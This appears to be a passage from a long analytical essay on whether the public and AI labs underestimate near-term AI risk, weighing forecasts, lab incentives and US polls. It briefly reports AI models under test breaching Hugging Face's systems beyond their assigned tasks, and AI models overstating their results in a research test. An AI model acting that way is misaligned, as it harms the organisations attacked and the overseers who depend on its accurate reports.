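# Do the Public and AI Labs Underestimate Near-Term AI Risk, and What Would Change Their Behaviour?

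## What the claim is and how it can be tested

Within a few years, artificial intelligence (AI) has gone from chatbots that answer questions to agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision. A handful of companies known as frontier labs, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, train the most capable systems. Several of their leaders have warned that the technology could do grave harm, while continuing to build it. Many writers conclude that people underestimate the danger, or that they see it and carry on as usual. This criticism intensified after models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that builds tools for AI developers, in July 2026. The following week, Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* found few people ready to acknowledge what the event implied.

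Near-term risk means serious harm that AI systems could cause, whether they exist now or are expected within about five years. For example, an AI agent could disable a hospital's network while doing some other task. A capability jump is a rise in what AI can do that is larger or faster than the earlier trend led people to expect. One example is that by September 2026 an unreleased OpenAI system had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI's chief executive had not expected that so soon, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026).

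Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims, or uses means, that its developers did not intend. For example, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the July models' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". A warning shot is an event short of catastrophe that shows a larger danger is real. The explainer *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* gives an AI trying to break out of a lab as the typical case. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, because of luck or a late rescue, as when two airliners turn away from a collision with seconds to spare. The same event can be both a warning shot and a near miss, but only if people hear about it.

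### The claim and its four parts

In its strongest form the claim runs as follows. AI systems are gaining ability faster than most people suppose, and harm grave enough to justify costly precautions could follow within a few years. The public does not see this, because few people use the best systems. The labs do see it and go on building, because each expects its rivals to build anyway. Forecasts and expert warnings have not changed this behaviour, and nothing short of a serious incident will. That is really four assertions:

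- (a) people misjudge how fast capability grows;
- (b) people misjudge the harm it will bring;
- (c) people judge correctly but do not act;
- (d) only an incident will move them.

Any of these can be true while others are false. They cannot all be true of the same people at the same time, because nobody can both misjudge a danger and judge it correctly. In the strong form, the public misjudges the danger and the labs fail to act on it, which avoids the contradiction. The distinction matters in practice because better forecasts and public information might correct a misjudgement, but they would do little to change a company that already knows the danger and has reasons to continue.

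### The fire-alarm argument

Much of the present debate goes back to *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the earliest writers on the dangers of AI. Yudkowsky argues that smoke from under a door is better evidence of fire than a ringing bell, yet people who hesitate at smoke will leave when the bell rings. In a well-known 1968 experiment, most groups of students stayed in a room that was filling with smoke. He thinks the bell works because it creates common knowledge. Everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody risks looking foolish by leaving.

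Yudkowsky then argues that there will be no such alarm for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically useful work. He first gives two historical examples. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw one. Yudkowsky reasons that if the inventors could not see the event coming, people who knew less could not have seen it either, because the date depends on what the best-informed team can do, not on what the average expert knows.

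The second step is that researchers tend to judge the distance to AGI by how hard their work feels with present tools. But tools improve, and frontier work always feels hard to the people doing it, so this feeling does not show how close AGI is. Yudkowsky once asked a panel of prominent researchers, most of whom had agreed that AGI was far off, to name the least impressive feat they were very confident nobody could achieve within two years. After a silence, there were two tentative replies. One of the feats named was a score of 80 to 90% on Winograd schemas, a test of common sense in reading pronouns. A few months later, results on that test rose unexpectedly, though not to 80%. Yudkowsky took the silence to mean that the confident claims that AGI was far off were not based on any model of progress.

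It follows that every sign will stay open to argument, and this is the central step. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, observers could reasonably conclude that chess was easier than they had thought. People proposed chess, Go, the Turing test, art and driving as signs that AGI was close, and *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* records that AI has passed all of these marks without wide agreement that AGI was near. Yudkowsky adds a "law of continued failure", under which an institution that has ignored many weak signs lacks the competence to respond well to a strong one.

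The essay drew good objections. Grace (2021), who had surveyed AI researchers about their expectations, disputes its account of alarms because people often ignore real ones. An early reader pointed out that people obey alarms partly because schools drill them from childhood. If so, institutions could train themselves to respond to an agreed sign, even an arbitrary one. Another reader objected to Yudkowsky's use of a survey as evidence of thoughtless forecasting. One group of researchers in that survey put the full automation of all occupations 121 years away, while another put machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people only 44 years away. The first group had already given dates for a series of particular occupations, and may have made each date later than the last to stay consistent.

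The fire-alarm argument is also in tension with a claim that many of its admirers now make. Yudkowsky predicted that no event short of AGI itself would bring people to act in good order, whereas under part (d), an incident will, and nothing else can. In July 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the labs closely, called the breach a "fire alarm" that nobody should squander, in *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things*. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, took some comfort from it, saying that most people refuse to believe in an obvious problem until it happens, but then do start to pay attention. However, an incident may show that a danger exists without settling how close the worst of it is. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports both Altman's announcement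 that AI had reached the point of surpassing humans and an expert's reply that the breach proved no such thing.

### The February 2020 comparison

The argument took a more popular form early in 2026. *AI could transform the economy by year's end* (2026), a column, opened with "It's February 2020 again" and attributed the view to many people in and around the AI industry. The best-known version was *Something big is happening in AI* by Matt Shumer (2026), the head of a small AI company. Shumer recalled the weeks when a few people were talking about a virus overseas and stocking up on toilet paper looked eccentric. He thought AI was in the same "this seems overblown" phase of something much bigger. Read reports in *A.I.'s pandemic moment* that the essay had 75 million views on the social network X, by X's own count.

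Besides the analogy, Shumer explains why people would underestimate AI. He says most people know it from free products, which he puts more than a year behind the paid ones, and many formed their opinion on the weak systems of 2023 and 2024. They therefore misjudge what AI can already do, as well as what it will do next. His evidence is mostly his own experience at work, where he describes an application in plain English, leaves for four hours and returns to finished software. This is testimony from someone who sells AI products, about the kind of work AI was then best at. The harm he has in mind is job loss. He advises people to subscribe to a better model, save money and practise for an hour a day, which would do little about the risk of AI systems that nobody can control.

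The comparison is also weak because people remember February 2020, when the alarm proved right, but not the months in which similar people gave similar warnings and nothing followed. Without those false alarms, it cannot show how much weight an early alarm deserves. Coogan, in *AI Is Not Covid*, put the pandemic parallel first among his disagreements with Shumer. Read preferred slower parallels, such as deindustrialisation or the internet, whose effects took decades and showed up in politics and social life as much as in economic statistics. He also expected the excitement to bottom out late in 2026 or early in 2027, as users met the practical limits of AI agents. The Navier–Stokes result in September fits badly with that forecast but does not undermine his point about slow social effects.

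Chilson and Frazier (2026) separate (a) from (b) in *Something big is happening in AI, but that's the only thing Shumer got right*. They accept that AI completes complex tasks at record speed but reject nearly everything Shumer infers from it. The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further and expect transformative effects to be slow, "on the timescale of decades", in a passage quoted in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*. If they are right, a person can be badly out of date about what AI can do and still have a sound idea of the harm it will cause in the next five years.

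### What would show each part true or false

Underestimating something means estimating it below a benchmark, so (a) and (b) have no meaning without one. The benchmark could be either what later happened or what better-informed people estimated at the time.

Capability outcomes arrive quickly and can be compared with dated predictions, but a single surprise proves little. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay gave the example of rolling a twenty-sided die until it shows a 1. The expected wait is always twenty rolls, even just before the 1 comes up, so a forecaster who gives that figure every time is right every time. Wright and Fermi may have been bad forecasters or merely unlucky, and two anecdotes are not enough to tell which. A long series of errors, mostly in the same direction, would count against forecasters.

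Claims about harm are harder to test because the worst outcomes in dispute have not occurred. Their absence is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, since a disaster with a 5% chance of happening each year has a 77% chance of not happening in five years. The main benchmark is therefore the estimates of better-informed people. Specialists know more than the public, but they have also chosen to work on AI, and some have careers or causes that depend on the answer. So when public and expert opinion differ, somebody is mistaken, but we can't tell who from the gap alone.

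Part (c) needs a different test, which compares what an organisation believed before an event with what it then did, giving most weight to actions that required a sacrifice. The word "only" in (d) is wrong if institutions have made sacrifices to take precautions based on forecasts alone. Serious incidents that led to no change would show that an incident is not enough either.

### How an informed lab can carry on

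A lab's leaders may understand the danger and keep building anyway, so the lab's behaviour doesn't show that they underestimate it. After the July breach, the journalist Shakeel Hashim, quoted by Scott Alexander in Astral Codex Ten, described the reasoning he saw behind an open letter from more than a thousand lab employees. He wrote that everyone thinks AI development might soon become very dangerous, no one thinks society is ready, and everyone thinks that stopping alone would achieve nothing because competitors would build the same systems. If all three beliefs are correct, a lab that stops alone bears all the losses from stopping while the world remains about as dangerous as before. Alexander guesses that removing any one company would slow progress by less than 10%. Further proof of the danger would not change that lab's choice, but an assurance that the others would stop too might.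 The third belief is convenient for the people who hold it, and it is an estimate that could be wrong.

Altman is an ambiguous example of the gap between knowing and acting. *Quote of the day by OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) revived his old remark, perhaps half a joke, that AI would probably end the world but "in the meantime, there’ll be great companies". Soon after the July breach, in an interview that Astral Codex Ten discusses, Altman called it the first security incident he had felt "viscerally". Alexander found this baffling because Altman had read the literature on AI risk, where such an event was a very common prediction. In September Altman told Fortune that he had had "almost a decade" to prepare for this moment and that the breach was OpenAI's biggest wake-up call. Perhaps he had always believed in the danger and only now felt it. Or perhaps he had believed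 in it in general but thought this particular event unlikely, which would be a misjudgement. His public statements don't make clear which is true, since that same summer, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI's Sam Altman just admitted he was "wrong" about AI*, he also regretted having made the technology seem "scary".

The labs' conduct can be explained in the same two ways. Mowshowitz found it remarkable that big AI companies warn so openly about their own product, but he also observed that they had left models unsupervised for long periods, with safeguards lowered and instructions to hack. Staff may have known this was dangerous and gone ahead because they were short of time, or they may not have realised that a test could escape containment. Only records from before the event can show which explanation is right, because they would show who had raised the specific hazard and how the lab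 responded.

### The kinds of evidence

Scored forecasts give the clearest measure of whether people misjudge capability, but they cover only questions that someone asked and that have since been resolved. Surveys show what the public and specialists believe and how much they differ, but not which group is right, and what people tell a pollster may have little to do with how they act. Experiments can isolate a cause, such as the effect of other people's calm, but the stakes are small and the subjects are rarely executives or ministers. Theorists can use formal models to prove that well-informed competitors would fail to slow down under stated assumptions, but the labs may not meet those assumptions.

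The history of accidents in fields such as aviation and nuclear power shows which warnings changed institutions, though historians write more about those warnings than about the ones that changed nothing. Records of AI incidents are more relevant but contain only what became public. The conduct of labs and governments before and after July 2026 is the most direct evidence on whether they act on what they know. However, it comes from a single event and the few months after it, and nobody can observe what the same people would have done without that event.

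## Forecasts compared with what happened

Scoring a forecast requires a stated probability, a deadline and an outcome that nobody can dispute. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0. Someone who answers 50% every time scores 0.25, and someone who gives 2% to an event that happens scores about 0.96. Part (a) of the claim depends on whether the errors mostly lie on one side.

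### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the participants as specialists in threats to humanity and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range prediction. The organisers gave the 169 participants 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, with some answers due within a few years and others not until 2100. They also wanted to learn whether people with opposing views could persuade one another.

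By the first scoring, the outcomes of 38 questions were known. Four of these questions were about what AI could do, and for those four, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcome.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
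| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups' forecasts were furthest off on the Olympiad, the leading contest for secondary-school students, with a Brier score of about 0.95 for the superforecasters and 0.84 for the experts. Multiplying each group's four probabilities gives the chance of all four outcomes as roughly 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters and 1 in 500 for the experts. That calculation assumes the outcomes were independent, but they were not, because the same few language models raised all the scores. It is fairer to say that both groups made one large error about how fast language models would improve than four separate errors.

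Participants overestimated progress in climate technology, so they did not underestimate technology in general. Superforecasters expected green hydrogen to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Participants also expected machines to remove at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they actually did. Experts were more optimistic than superforecasters about both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Specialists may simply expect more progress in whatever field they work on. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

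Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that did not occur. The Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between accuracy on the short-run questions and beliefs about catastrophe by 2100, so the scores give no reason to trust either the most worried or the least worried participants more.

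### People who expected fast progress

Another group's forecasts were much more accurate. At the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked its readers and followers to predict the state of AI a year later, and 421 did. Half expected machines that outdo workers at every task by 2030, and three-quarters gave such machines more than a 10% chance of causing an outcome as bad as human extinction. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, by the research group Epoch AI, compares their median forecasts with the results.

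| Measure | When asked | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, professional hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
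| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The median forecast was almost exact on two of the five tests, too high on one and too low on two. Some respondents had the advantage of knowing about o3, a model which OpenAI announced around the time the survey opened and which by itself raised the FrontierMath record from 2% to 24%. Even so, people who followed the field closely and expected a lot from it could predict test scores a year ahead, which the tournament's participants could not do over three years. Part (a) of the claim is therefore true of only some well-informed people.

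The same respondents did worse on events outside the test suites. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its own rating of chemical and biological risk from medium to high, and it did. They underestimated revenue by almost half. Epoch AI argues that confusion over the wording explains only part of that gap, since the true rate grew about 4.8-fold in a year. They also expected about three times as much public concern as there was, perhaps because people immersed in AI assume that everyone else has noticed it too.

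The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), of more than 330 experts, 60 superforecasters and a sample of the public. One of its questions is about the longest software tasks, measured in hours of skilled human work, that an AI model completes 80% of the time. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, produces this measure. When the panel's eighth wave opened on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the public 3. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that on 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. In under three weeks, the record had risen by more than four-fifths of the increase that the median expert expected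 by the end of the year.

That wave also repeated a question from summer 2025 about how important AI will be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where 7 is about the level of credit cards and 8 that of electricity. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, and the public's from 7.18 to 7.25. The direction of an unbiased forecaster's next revision should be unpredictable, so a long series of upward revisions would suggest systematic underestimation. This is only one revision, though, and others have moved both ways. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) follows the researchers behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI surpasses people within a few years. In 2025, three of them moved their AGI dates later, and in 2026 two of those three moved them earlier again. Most of the panel's latest published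 wave, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, can't be scored for decades because it covers long-term benefits such as life expectancy in 2100.

### Biology on paper and at the bench

Forecasters have made large errors in both directions about whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 specialists and 22 leading generalist forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert said 0.3%. That estimate rose to 1.5% if, by early 2026, AI could match the best team of experts on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers how to fix experiments that have gone wrong.

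Most participants did not expect that result until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had reached it by April 2025, within months of the survey. This links parts (a) and (b) of the claim unusually closely. An expert who held both median views had, by their own estimates, underrated the danger fivefold only because they misjudged what AI could do.

In a later laboratory trial, by contrast, forecasters overestimated how much AI would help. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks and all the materials for tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus several language models from mid-2025, some with their biological safeguards removed. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compares the results with predictions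 from 77 forecasters. The median forecast was that 12% of novices would complete all three core tasks without AI and 27% would with it. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%.

Virologists made the least accurate forecasts, with medians of 30% and 40%, against 8% and 16% for superforecasters. They may have underestimated how much of their own skill is manual. A model can identify why an experiment failed without being able to teach someone the practical skill to do it, which would reconcile the results of the written test and the trial. But the trial was small, with about five successes in one group and four in the other, too few to rule out a modest benefit, and the models are now more than a year old. When 65 of the forecasters learned the result, 26 lowered their estimate of epidemic risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

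### Mathematics and paid work in 2026

In August and September 2025, LEAP asked for the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute has offered a million dollars for each of these seven problems since 2000, and mathematicians had solved one by the time of the survey. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gives the experts' median forecast as 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. For 2030, a quarter of the experts put the chance at 50% or more, and another quarter put it at 10% or less.

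The optimists cited the Olympiad result, the fact that a proof can be checked, and a January 2025 statement by the head of Google DeepMind that a solution was a year or eighteen months away. The pessimists replied that Olympiad problems can be solved in an afternoon with known techniques, whereas these can take a whole career. Several thought that language models would need a completely new design. One quoted the Clay Institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that we were "very far away from AI being able to say anything serious" about these problems.

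About a year later, an OpenAI system had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Anthropic's Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities confirmed the proof by computer in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). A group of only 21 forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, had predicted that the Riemann hypothesis would be solved in December 2059.

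But the official scoring may make sceptics look more accurate than they were. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Institute says so, and the institute waits at least two years after publication. Mayland therefore gave only 2% for 2027, but 40% for 2030, about twice the panel's median. Under those rules, a proof published in late 2026 cannot meet a 2027 deadline. Low forecasts for 2027 will score well even though the capability arrived. Some panellists gave low figures because of the waiting period, but it is unclear from their answers how many also doubted that AI could do the mathematics.

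The proofs were part of a much wider change. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, posted on the forum LessWrong, djbinder (December 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for one year was four. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of recent human ones, although many observers had supposed that AI was mainly good at finding counterexamples, which can be easier than proving a general statement.

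AI agents have also improved quickly at paid work. The Remote Labor Index measures how often they complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) introduced the benchmark, the best agent scored 2.5%. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, while two other leading models scored about 21%. The best agent still fell short on most projects, but a sixteenfold rise in thirteen months would have surprised anyone who extended the early scores in a straight line. This is weaker evidence of misjudgement than the evidence from mathematics, because it doesn't compare the result with anyone's dated forecast.

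### Forecasts that came too early

Optimistic forecasts about AI have repeatedly been wrong. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, notes that forecasters have historically tended to place AGI roughly 15 to 25 years ahead, whatever the year. Surveyed researchers recently moved their median date from 2061 to 2047, which was 24 years away when they gave it and so still within that range. The review leaves open whether they were responding to evidence or repeating the old habit.

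Prominent people have often been wrong on much shorter horizons. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous website, had settled five well-known predictions by September 2026 and marked four as missed: that AI would make radiologists obsolete, that it would write 90% of code by 2025, that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and that agents would join the workforce that year. The one correct prediction was the Olympiad gold medal. The site picks the loudest predictions, so its one-in-five success rate is weak evidence about forecasters in general. The annual State of AI Report has graded its own predictions over a longer period. Its *Predictions* (2026) counts 31 hits, 8 partial hits and 20 misses among 59 predictions made from 2018 to 2024. Its publishers point out that most of these were bold predictions of unlikely events, and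 that predicting "nothing unusual" would have scored better.

Three of the four failures on the Ledger's list concern AI taking over people's work, while the forecasts that proved too cautious mostly concern test scores and problems with checkable answers. AI research falls between the two. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in writing. Two newer models did better, but they had already been exposed to the method. The models had no answer to check against at each step and had to decide for themselves which ideas deserved an expensive trial.

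This result counts against the view that success in mathematics already carries over to every kind of research. However, it was not a scored forecast, and such results can become obsolete within a few months.

### Warnings of harm and the record since

Warnings about harm seldom include both a probability and a date, so most can be compared only roughly with what happened. Four were specific enough to attempt a closer comparison.

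**Deepfakes in the 2024 elections.** In January 2024 the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2024* ranked misinformation, including AI-generated misinformation, as the most severe global risk of the next two years, when about three billion people were due to vote. *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (Kapoor and Narayanan, December 2024) examined a collection compiled by *Wired*. Half showed no intent to deceive, and Kapoor and Narayanan judged that ordinary editing could have produced much the same deception cheaply in the other cases. The collection cannot include fakes that nobody detected, and Kapoor and Narayanan have a stake in the wider argument, but no deepfake is known to have decided a major election that year. The warning overstated the near-term harm, although deepfakes were as easy to make as the Forum had assumed.

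**AI-assisted cyberattacks.** Warnings about these attacks look more accurate. In November 2025 Anthropic reported, in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, that a Chinese state-backed group had used Claude against about thirty organisations, with the AI doing most of the work. In July 2026, AI models breached Hugging Face without a human attacker directing them. The effect on financial losses is less clear. Losses from cyber-enabled crime reported to the FBI rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). But the FBI's annual figures show that losses also more than doubled between 2020 and 2022, before criminals had access to capable chatbots, so the trend alone doesn't show how much of the recent increase is due to AI.

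**Biological misuse.** Nobody has publicly shown that AI contributed to an epidemic or an attack with many deaths. The experts quoted above would have expected this whether they put the yearly risk at 0.3% or 1.5%, so it barely tests their forecasts.

**Job loss.** Radiologists are still working years after the date by which AI was predicted to replace them. *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (Yale Budget Lab, October 2025) found no discernible disruption to the American labour market as a whole since ChatGPT's release. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson and colleagues, August 2025) used payroll records and found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to others. The two findings are compatible, since a loss confined to young people in a few occupations would hardly show in national totals. Both studies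 predate the AI agents of 2026, which can do far more of an office job.

### Is AI a normal technology?

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology* offers a possible explanation for why capabilities have advanced quickly while their consequences have come slowly. It argues that AI's benefits and risks arise mainly when people use it, not when a lab invents it, so faster invention need not bring faster effects. The essay gives several reasons why use lags behind invention, and the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, quotes them at length in its reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*.

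Safety is one reason AI adoption is slow. Narayanan and Kapoor compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people, such as who gets bail or insurance, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. They think institutions are right to be slow, citing a hospital tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. Another reason is that some knowledge comes only from experience in the world, where mistakes can do harm. A program can learn chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because each stage had to be safe before the next could begin. Narayanan and Kapoor add that user counts overstate adoption. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

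They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is above zero. They want governments to invest in resilience, the capacity to absorb surprises, rather than try to stop AI from spreading.

The AI Futures Project replies that Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the most cautious users, when the boldest users determine how fast AI spreads. In one survey, 76% of doctors were using ChatGPT in clinical decisions, often without their institution's involvement. In another, the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. The group also argues that the two decades spent developing self-driving cars reflect how inefficiently current AI learns, not a law of nature, since a teenager can learn to drive in about twenty hours of practice. It rejects the category of speculative risk as well, arguing that uncertainty about a danger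 does not justify ignoring it. Forecasters also disagree widely about nuclear war, and in early 2020 many people dismissed the risk of a pandemic as speculative because the forecasts relied on unproven assumptions.

They disagree most about the labs themselves. The AI Futures Project expects that within two to ten years AI will do the work of improving AI, in a loop that ends with systems far beyond human ability. If so, how cautiously hospitals and courts adopt AI would hardly matter, because labs use the AI they invent and don't need a regulator's approval first. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's role in research to grow gradually, and suspect that a field with too many papers may become worse at adopting new ideas.

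The evidence since then is mixed. AI has progressed much further and faster in mathematics than the phrase "normal technology" would suggest, and revenue growth shows that customers pay for the results. But surveys of who has ever used AI do not resolve the point about working hours, and the AI Futures Project concedes that one study found AI made programmers slower. Epoch AI's research test has so far provided little evidence for the self-improvement loop. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project's expected dates had become only slightly earlier by mid-2026.

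One of Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions is precise enough to check. They said that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because such events are largely unpredictable and good human forecasters are already near the limit of possible accuracy. In the second quarter of 2025, a team of the best AI forecasters trailed Metaculus's professionals by 20 points per question. By summer 2026 the gap was 0.26 points, far too small to distinguish from chance (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). De Neufville (2026) writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI now seems close to the best human forecasters, a change from the view De Neufville held a year earlier. Alexander (2026) says in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that specialised systems equal or beat them.

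A tie is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's theory, so their prediction has held so far. But the gap closed within about a year, and if the machines pull well ahead in 2027, the theory will have failed a test they chose.

### What the scores leave open

The superforecasters who gave the Olympiad gold a 2.3% chance may have been unlucky, since about one in every 43 events with that probability should happen, but bad luck becomes a less plausible explanation with each further surprise. Forecasts of catastrophe can't be checked against a series of outcomes. In the 2022 tournament, experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3% and superforecasters put it at 0.4%. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* raises the question of who would have been right if humanity is still here in 2100. Survival would be less than 3% more likely under the superforecasters' figure than under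 the experts' (99.6% against 97%), so it would give almost no reason to prefer the lower one. By the same arithmetic, it would take about 250 years without a human-caused epidemic to favour a yearly risk of 0.3% over one of 1.5% by twenty to one.

This weakens a popular sceptical argument. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) argues that people should become more doubtful of near-term catastrophe because in sixty years nobody has seen an AI improve itself without limit or become lethally misaligned. That absence is evidence only against people who expected these events by now. *AI 2027*, one of the two main works he criticises, forecast superhuman AI in about 2027, so both sides had predicted that it would not exist in November 2025. He also described the models of that time as "narrow, statistically trained artefacts". Less than a year later, such models were proving famous conjectures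 and breaking into another company's systems.

Some forecasts are hard to score because of how the organisers define the predicted event. LEAP will treat AGI as having arrived when more than half its own panel agrees that it has, so panellists are partly predicting each other's opinions. Questions like this can easily mislead. Readers commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* pointed out that the institute had misreported one, and it revised both the post and the underlying report.

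A high test score leads to harm only if a person or system has a motive and the practical skill to carry out the act, and the target lacks adequate defences. Labs also train their models with well-known tests in mind, so scores can rise faster than usefulness. The Active Site trial is the best example of a gap between test scores and practical skill. The 2024 deepfakes suggest another gap, between ability and effect, since plenty of people could make them but few voters seem to have changed their minds.

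Finally, harm may be absent because somebody acted on the warning. The biological-risk experts thought that if AI let half of all non-experts synthesise influenza, the yearly risk would be 1.25%, but that it would fall to 0.4% if labs prevented users from bypassing safeguards and DNA suppliers had to screen their customers. If those measures work, an accurate warning will look like a false alarm. But anyone can give this explanation for any disaster that doesn't happen, so it needs evidence. Researchers can sometimes test it by removing the precaution, as Active Site did when it removed the safeguards from some of its models. The novices still did no better with AI, so in that laboratory in 2025 lack of skill held them back.

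## What surveys of the public and of experts show

Most of the forecasters discussed above follow AI closely. Opinion polls are the main evidence about everybody else, and nearly all the recent ones cover only the United States. They find that Americans are worried about AI, which suggests that most don't think it is safe. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys that asked about AI in different ways. In every one, more people had a negative view than a positive one.

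Roser used only probability samples, in which the pollster picks people at random, for example from phone numbers or addresses. He left out polls of volunteers who sign up to a website, because these can be very inaccurate. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, but when the Pew Research Center asked a random sample the same question, 3% agreed. Several well-known polls about AI rely on volunteers.

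### How worried people are

In June 2026 Pew asked 3,488 adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Roser reports that 52% were more concerned and 9% more excited, a ratio of more than five to one. In 2021 the ratio was about two to one. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that, for the first time, a majority of adults under 30 (55%) were more concerned than excited.

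Three other pollsters repeated questions from earlier years: Quinnipiac University Poll in *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Gallup, with Bentley University, in *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), and Ipsos in a survey covered by Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026).

| Poll | Dates and sample in 2026 | View | 2026 | Earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
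| Quinnipiac University Poll | 19–23 March, 1,397 adults | AI will do more harm than good in my daily life | 55% | 44% (April 2025) |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | the same | AI will reduce job opportunities | 70% | 56% (April 2025) |
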